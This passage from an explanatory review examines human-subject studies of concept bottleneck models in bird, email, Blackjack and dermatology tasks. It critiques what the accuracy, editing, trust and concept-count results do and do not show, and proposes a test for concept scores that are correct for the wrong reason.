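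On emails that the model got wrong, people who saw only its answer were right 55% of the time, and people who also saw fixed concepts were right 68% of the time. People who worked without the model did about as well as the fixed-concept group. So the concepts seem to have undone the harm of seeing a wrong answer, without making people more accurate than they would have been alone.

This benefit didn't appear in the bird task. Judging from the paper's averages, people with fixed concepts were right on roughly half of the photographs the model got wrong, compared with about 55% for the answer-only group and nearly 70% for the unsupported group. These figures are approximate because the averages were rounded, and the differences were not statistically significant. When the model was right, people with fixed concepts were right 90% of the time, versus 85% for the answer-only group and 74% for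 the unsupported group. On this task, the concepts seem to have helped mainly by making people more likely to accept correct answers.

The design also allows another explanation, because only the concept groups received a list of the six features, with definitions and the class that each feature indicates. Someone who has just read that a striped chest suggests a Savannah sparrow can use that tip without looking at the model's output. No group received the list without the model, so the study can't separate the value of the model's concept predictions from the value of the list.

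### Who edits, and does it help?

Participants who could edit concepts mostly changed the right ones. For the birds, they changed 33% of the values that disagreed with the reference labels and 5% of those that agreed. For the emails, the figures were 22% and 9%. The email concepts were harder to judge. Two of the researchers independently labelled the study items and agreed on 90% of the bird concepts but only 74% of the email concepts.

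About a third of the people who could edit never did (31 of 87 for the emails and 30 of 86 for the birds). Excluding them raises accuracy in the editable bird group from 83% to 86%, significantly higher than the answer-only group's 79%, though only just (p = 0.049). No such difference appeared for the emails.

Bogani and colleagues acknowledge that keener participants may have been more likely to edit. They doubt that this explains the whole result, because leaving out the non-editors didn't bring a comparable improvement on the emails. Their own estimates weaken this argument, because leaving out the non-editors raised the editable group's odds of a correct answer, relative to the answer-only group, from 1.39 to 1.89 for the birds and from 1.15 to 1.41 for the emails. The people who edited were therefore better than average on both tasks. Editing itself showed no benefit on the emails, since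 participants were right on 82% of those where they changed something and 83% of those where they didn't.

For the birds, the corresponding figures were 88% and 79%. These results may be weaker evidence for editing than they appear, because the instructions also asked people to adjust the concepts to match their own view even when they agreed with the model's answer. Some people may therefore have edited the concepts to fit a decision they had already made.

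Human corrections were much less effective than simulated ones. The bird model's label predictor f identified all 59 test images correctly when given the dataset's concept labels, but participants who edited concepts were right on only 65% of the photographs that the model got wrong.

Exclusions may also have skewed the bird study's results. The researchers excluded 38% of the people they recruited, mostly for failing attention checks, and 130 of the 196 who failed were in the unsupported group. The people left in that group may have been unusually attentive, which would make the benefit of support look smaller than it is. To even out the groups, the researchers also stopped assigning people at random after the first 400, but the results for those 400 alone were the same.

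### Confidence and trust

Editable concepts raised people's median confidence in their bird classifications from 3 with no support to 4, on a scale from 0 to 6. Confidence in the email classifications didn't differ between groups.

Overall trust in the model didn't differ significantly between the three supported groups on either task. People who edited rated the system lower than the answer-only group did on one of the eight questionnaire items, whether it could do the task better than a novice. Editing may have drawn their attention to the model's mistakes, or people who already doubted the model may have edited more.

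An exploratory analysis of the bird data covered cases where the model's answer was right but some of its concepts were wrong. With fixed concepts, each additional wrong concept multiplied the odds that a participant would accept the correct answer by 0.72, while with editable concepts the odds did not fall. The two trends differed significantly, but neither was significant by itself, so this is only weak evidence that visible concept errors make people reject correct answers.

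These results come from models whose halves were trained independently. Editing might help less with other designs, because an f trained on g's own scores can perform badly on true values, as the correction experiments showed. The participants were lay people choosing between two classes, and without feedback they had little chance to learn when the model was reliable.

### How many concepts can a person use?

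Bogani and colleagues used only six concepts, partly because of an earlier study, *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022). In that study, 125 online workers marked which of 8, 16 or 32 listed concepts were present in a photograph. An interface used those marks to compute scores for four classes, and the workers then guessed which class a model had chosen. A comparison group saw ten example images for each class instead of concepts.

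| Explanation | Share of present concepts recognised | Median time per image | Model's choice identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| Example images | – | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

The researchers used only photographs for which correct marks would give the model's choice the highest score, so someone who recognised every concept could have been right every time. Participants' mistakes removed most of the advantage that concepts might have had over example images.

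When participants could choose between explanations with 4 to 64 concepts, 82% preferred 8, 16 or 32, and only 6% preferred 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a limit of 32. The evidence for that limit is largely participants' preference, since the study didn't test how well people perform with more than 32 concepts, and recognition had already dropped by almost eleven percentage points between 8 and 16. The task was also more work than reading a concept bottleneck model's output, because participants had to judge every concept themselves. A doctor who checks only the surprising values might cope with a longer list, but people seem unlikely to check all 112 of the usual bird concepts for each photograph.

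### Dermatologists

Experts already know the concepts, so a checklist should teach them less. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) gave 12 doctors and trainees with dermatology expertise ten photographs each and asked them to distinguish melanoma from seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The model used 22 concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale", and was right on 70% of the photographs. All participants could adjust the concept values with sliders, and half also saw an attribution map for each concept.

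Doctors with maps were right 81.7% of the time, compared with 75.0% for those without. With six doctors in each group, the difference was four answers out of 60 and was not statistically significant. Doctors with maps also made only 11 edits, compared with 82 in the other group. Furby and colleagues suggest that the maps gave these doctors enough insight into the model, but the doctors may simply have lost interest in the sliders. Since every doctor saw concepts, we can't tell from this study whether the concepts themselves helped.

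The doctors' edits generally made the concept values more accurate, but the model's diagnoses mostly did not improve. Only 14 of the 93 edits changed the model's diagnosis. The doctors' own diagnoses matched the model's initial one 77.5% of the time. The model's initial diagnosis was right only 70% of the time, so the doctors must have accepted some wrong ones.

A companion experiment with 104 lay people used Blackjack, with concepts such as the total value of the player's hand. Showing concepts raised the share of correct moves from 84.6% to 91.0% with an accurate model and from 78.1% to 81.4% with a less accurate one. Players who edited concepts agreed with the model more often, but their moves were not significantly better.

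Larger studies with clinicians have used explanations that combine named concepts with highlighted regions. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, built a system that detects features of melanoma, such as grey patterns, and diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two. This is a concept bottleneck with a counting rule as its label predictor. Clinicians diagnosed images first without help, then with the system's diagnosis, and finally with its diagnosis, the features it had found, and Grad-CAM outlines of the matching regions.

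| | Answer only | Answer with features and outlines |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the system | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement when the system was wrong | 63.0% | 67.9% |

The clinicians' balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on harmless moles, was 66.2% without help. Of the three differences in the table, only the rise in overall agreement was significant. Yet the explanations raised the clinicians' confidence in their diagnoses by about 12% and their trust in the system by about 18%.

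Higher trust without better decisions is a warning sign, especially if people also follow more of the system's mistakes. There is only weak evidence that they did so here, but the result doesn't show that the explanations helped clinicians catch errors. When the clinician and the system agreed on a melanoma diagnosis, trust also tended to be higher if the system listed the features that the clinician had already picked. A system can therefore gain trust by naming the features a doctor expects to see, regardless of how it detects them.

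A follow-up study had a better result. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) tracked the eye movements of 76 dermatologists as they diagnosed 16 images. Balanced accuracy was 79.9% with the AI's answer alone and 82.7% with explanations, a significant difference. The gain was less than half an image per doctor, and 34 doctors improved and 20 got worse. All of them diagnosed the images with the answer alone first, then the same images with explanations at least two weeks later, so practice may account for some of the gain.

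This newer system was no longer a strict bottleneck. The researchers had added a separate output for the diagnosis to improve accuracy, so the features on the screen did not determine the answer. If the explanations did help, they did so without showing how the model reached its diagnosis. Pointing out a suspicious patch of skin can improve a person's decision even if the model reached its own answer another way.

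### Concepts that are right for the wrong reason

In Bogani's bird study, the researchers renamed some concepts to make them easier to understand. They trained one detector on labels for "brown crown", which describes a colour, but showed its output as "crested head", which they defined as a tuft or raised group of feathers. They showed the output of another detector, trained on the colour of the nape, as "warm-coloured eyebrow". People shown these concepts still classified the birds better than people without support, so an improvement in decisions doesn't show that the scores measure what their names describe.

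The screen also simplified f's input by showing each concept as present or absent, while f received a graded score. The instructions warned participants that the same set of detected features could lead to different answers. Clicking a concept replaced its graded score with the most extreme value in the opposite direction.

More fundamentally, participants saw the image and the concept values but not how g had computed the values from the image. If g had produced a correct narrowing score from the clinic's marker, a radiologist would see a narrowed joint on the film and leave the score unchanged. Participants in the bird task similarly left 95% of the correct values unchanged.

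People can sometimes spot a bad reason when it has a name. Volunteers did so when they removed concepts from the retrofitted classifiers of Yuksekgonul and colleagues. Those faults were in the visible step from concepts to label, where a marker that raises the narrowing score doesn't appear.

Attribution maps could in principle expose the marker, but studies that show people maps for concepts have mostly tested other things. In *Enhancing Bottleneck Concept Learning in Image Classification*, participants chose a phrase to describe the region a map highlighted. In *Show and Tell* (2025), they judged how far a set of images shared a concept, and in *FaCT* (2025), 38 people judged how interpretable concepts were, with and without maps. People can do all of these tasks without questioning whether a concept score is based on the right evidence.

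The dermatology studies came closer, because doctors used the maps while making diagnoses, but none of them deliberately included concept values that were correct for a bad reason. A direct test would mix ordinary knee films with films on which the narrowing score is correct but comes from the marker. Some radiologists would see only the concept values, and others would also see maps that had passed a check with a known answer. The researchers would measure whether the radiologists with maps relied less on scores that came from the marker, and whether they also began to reject sound scores.
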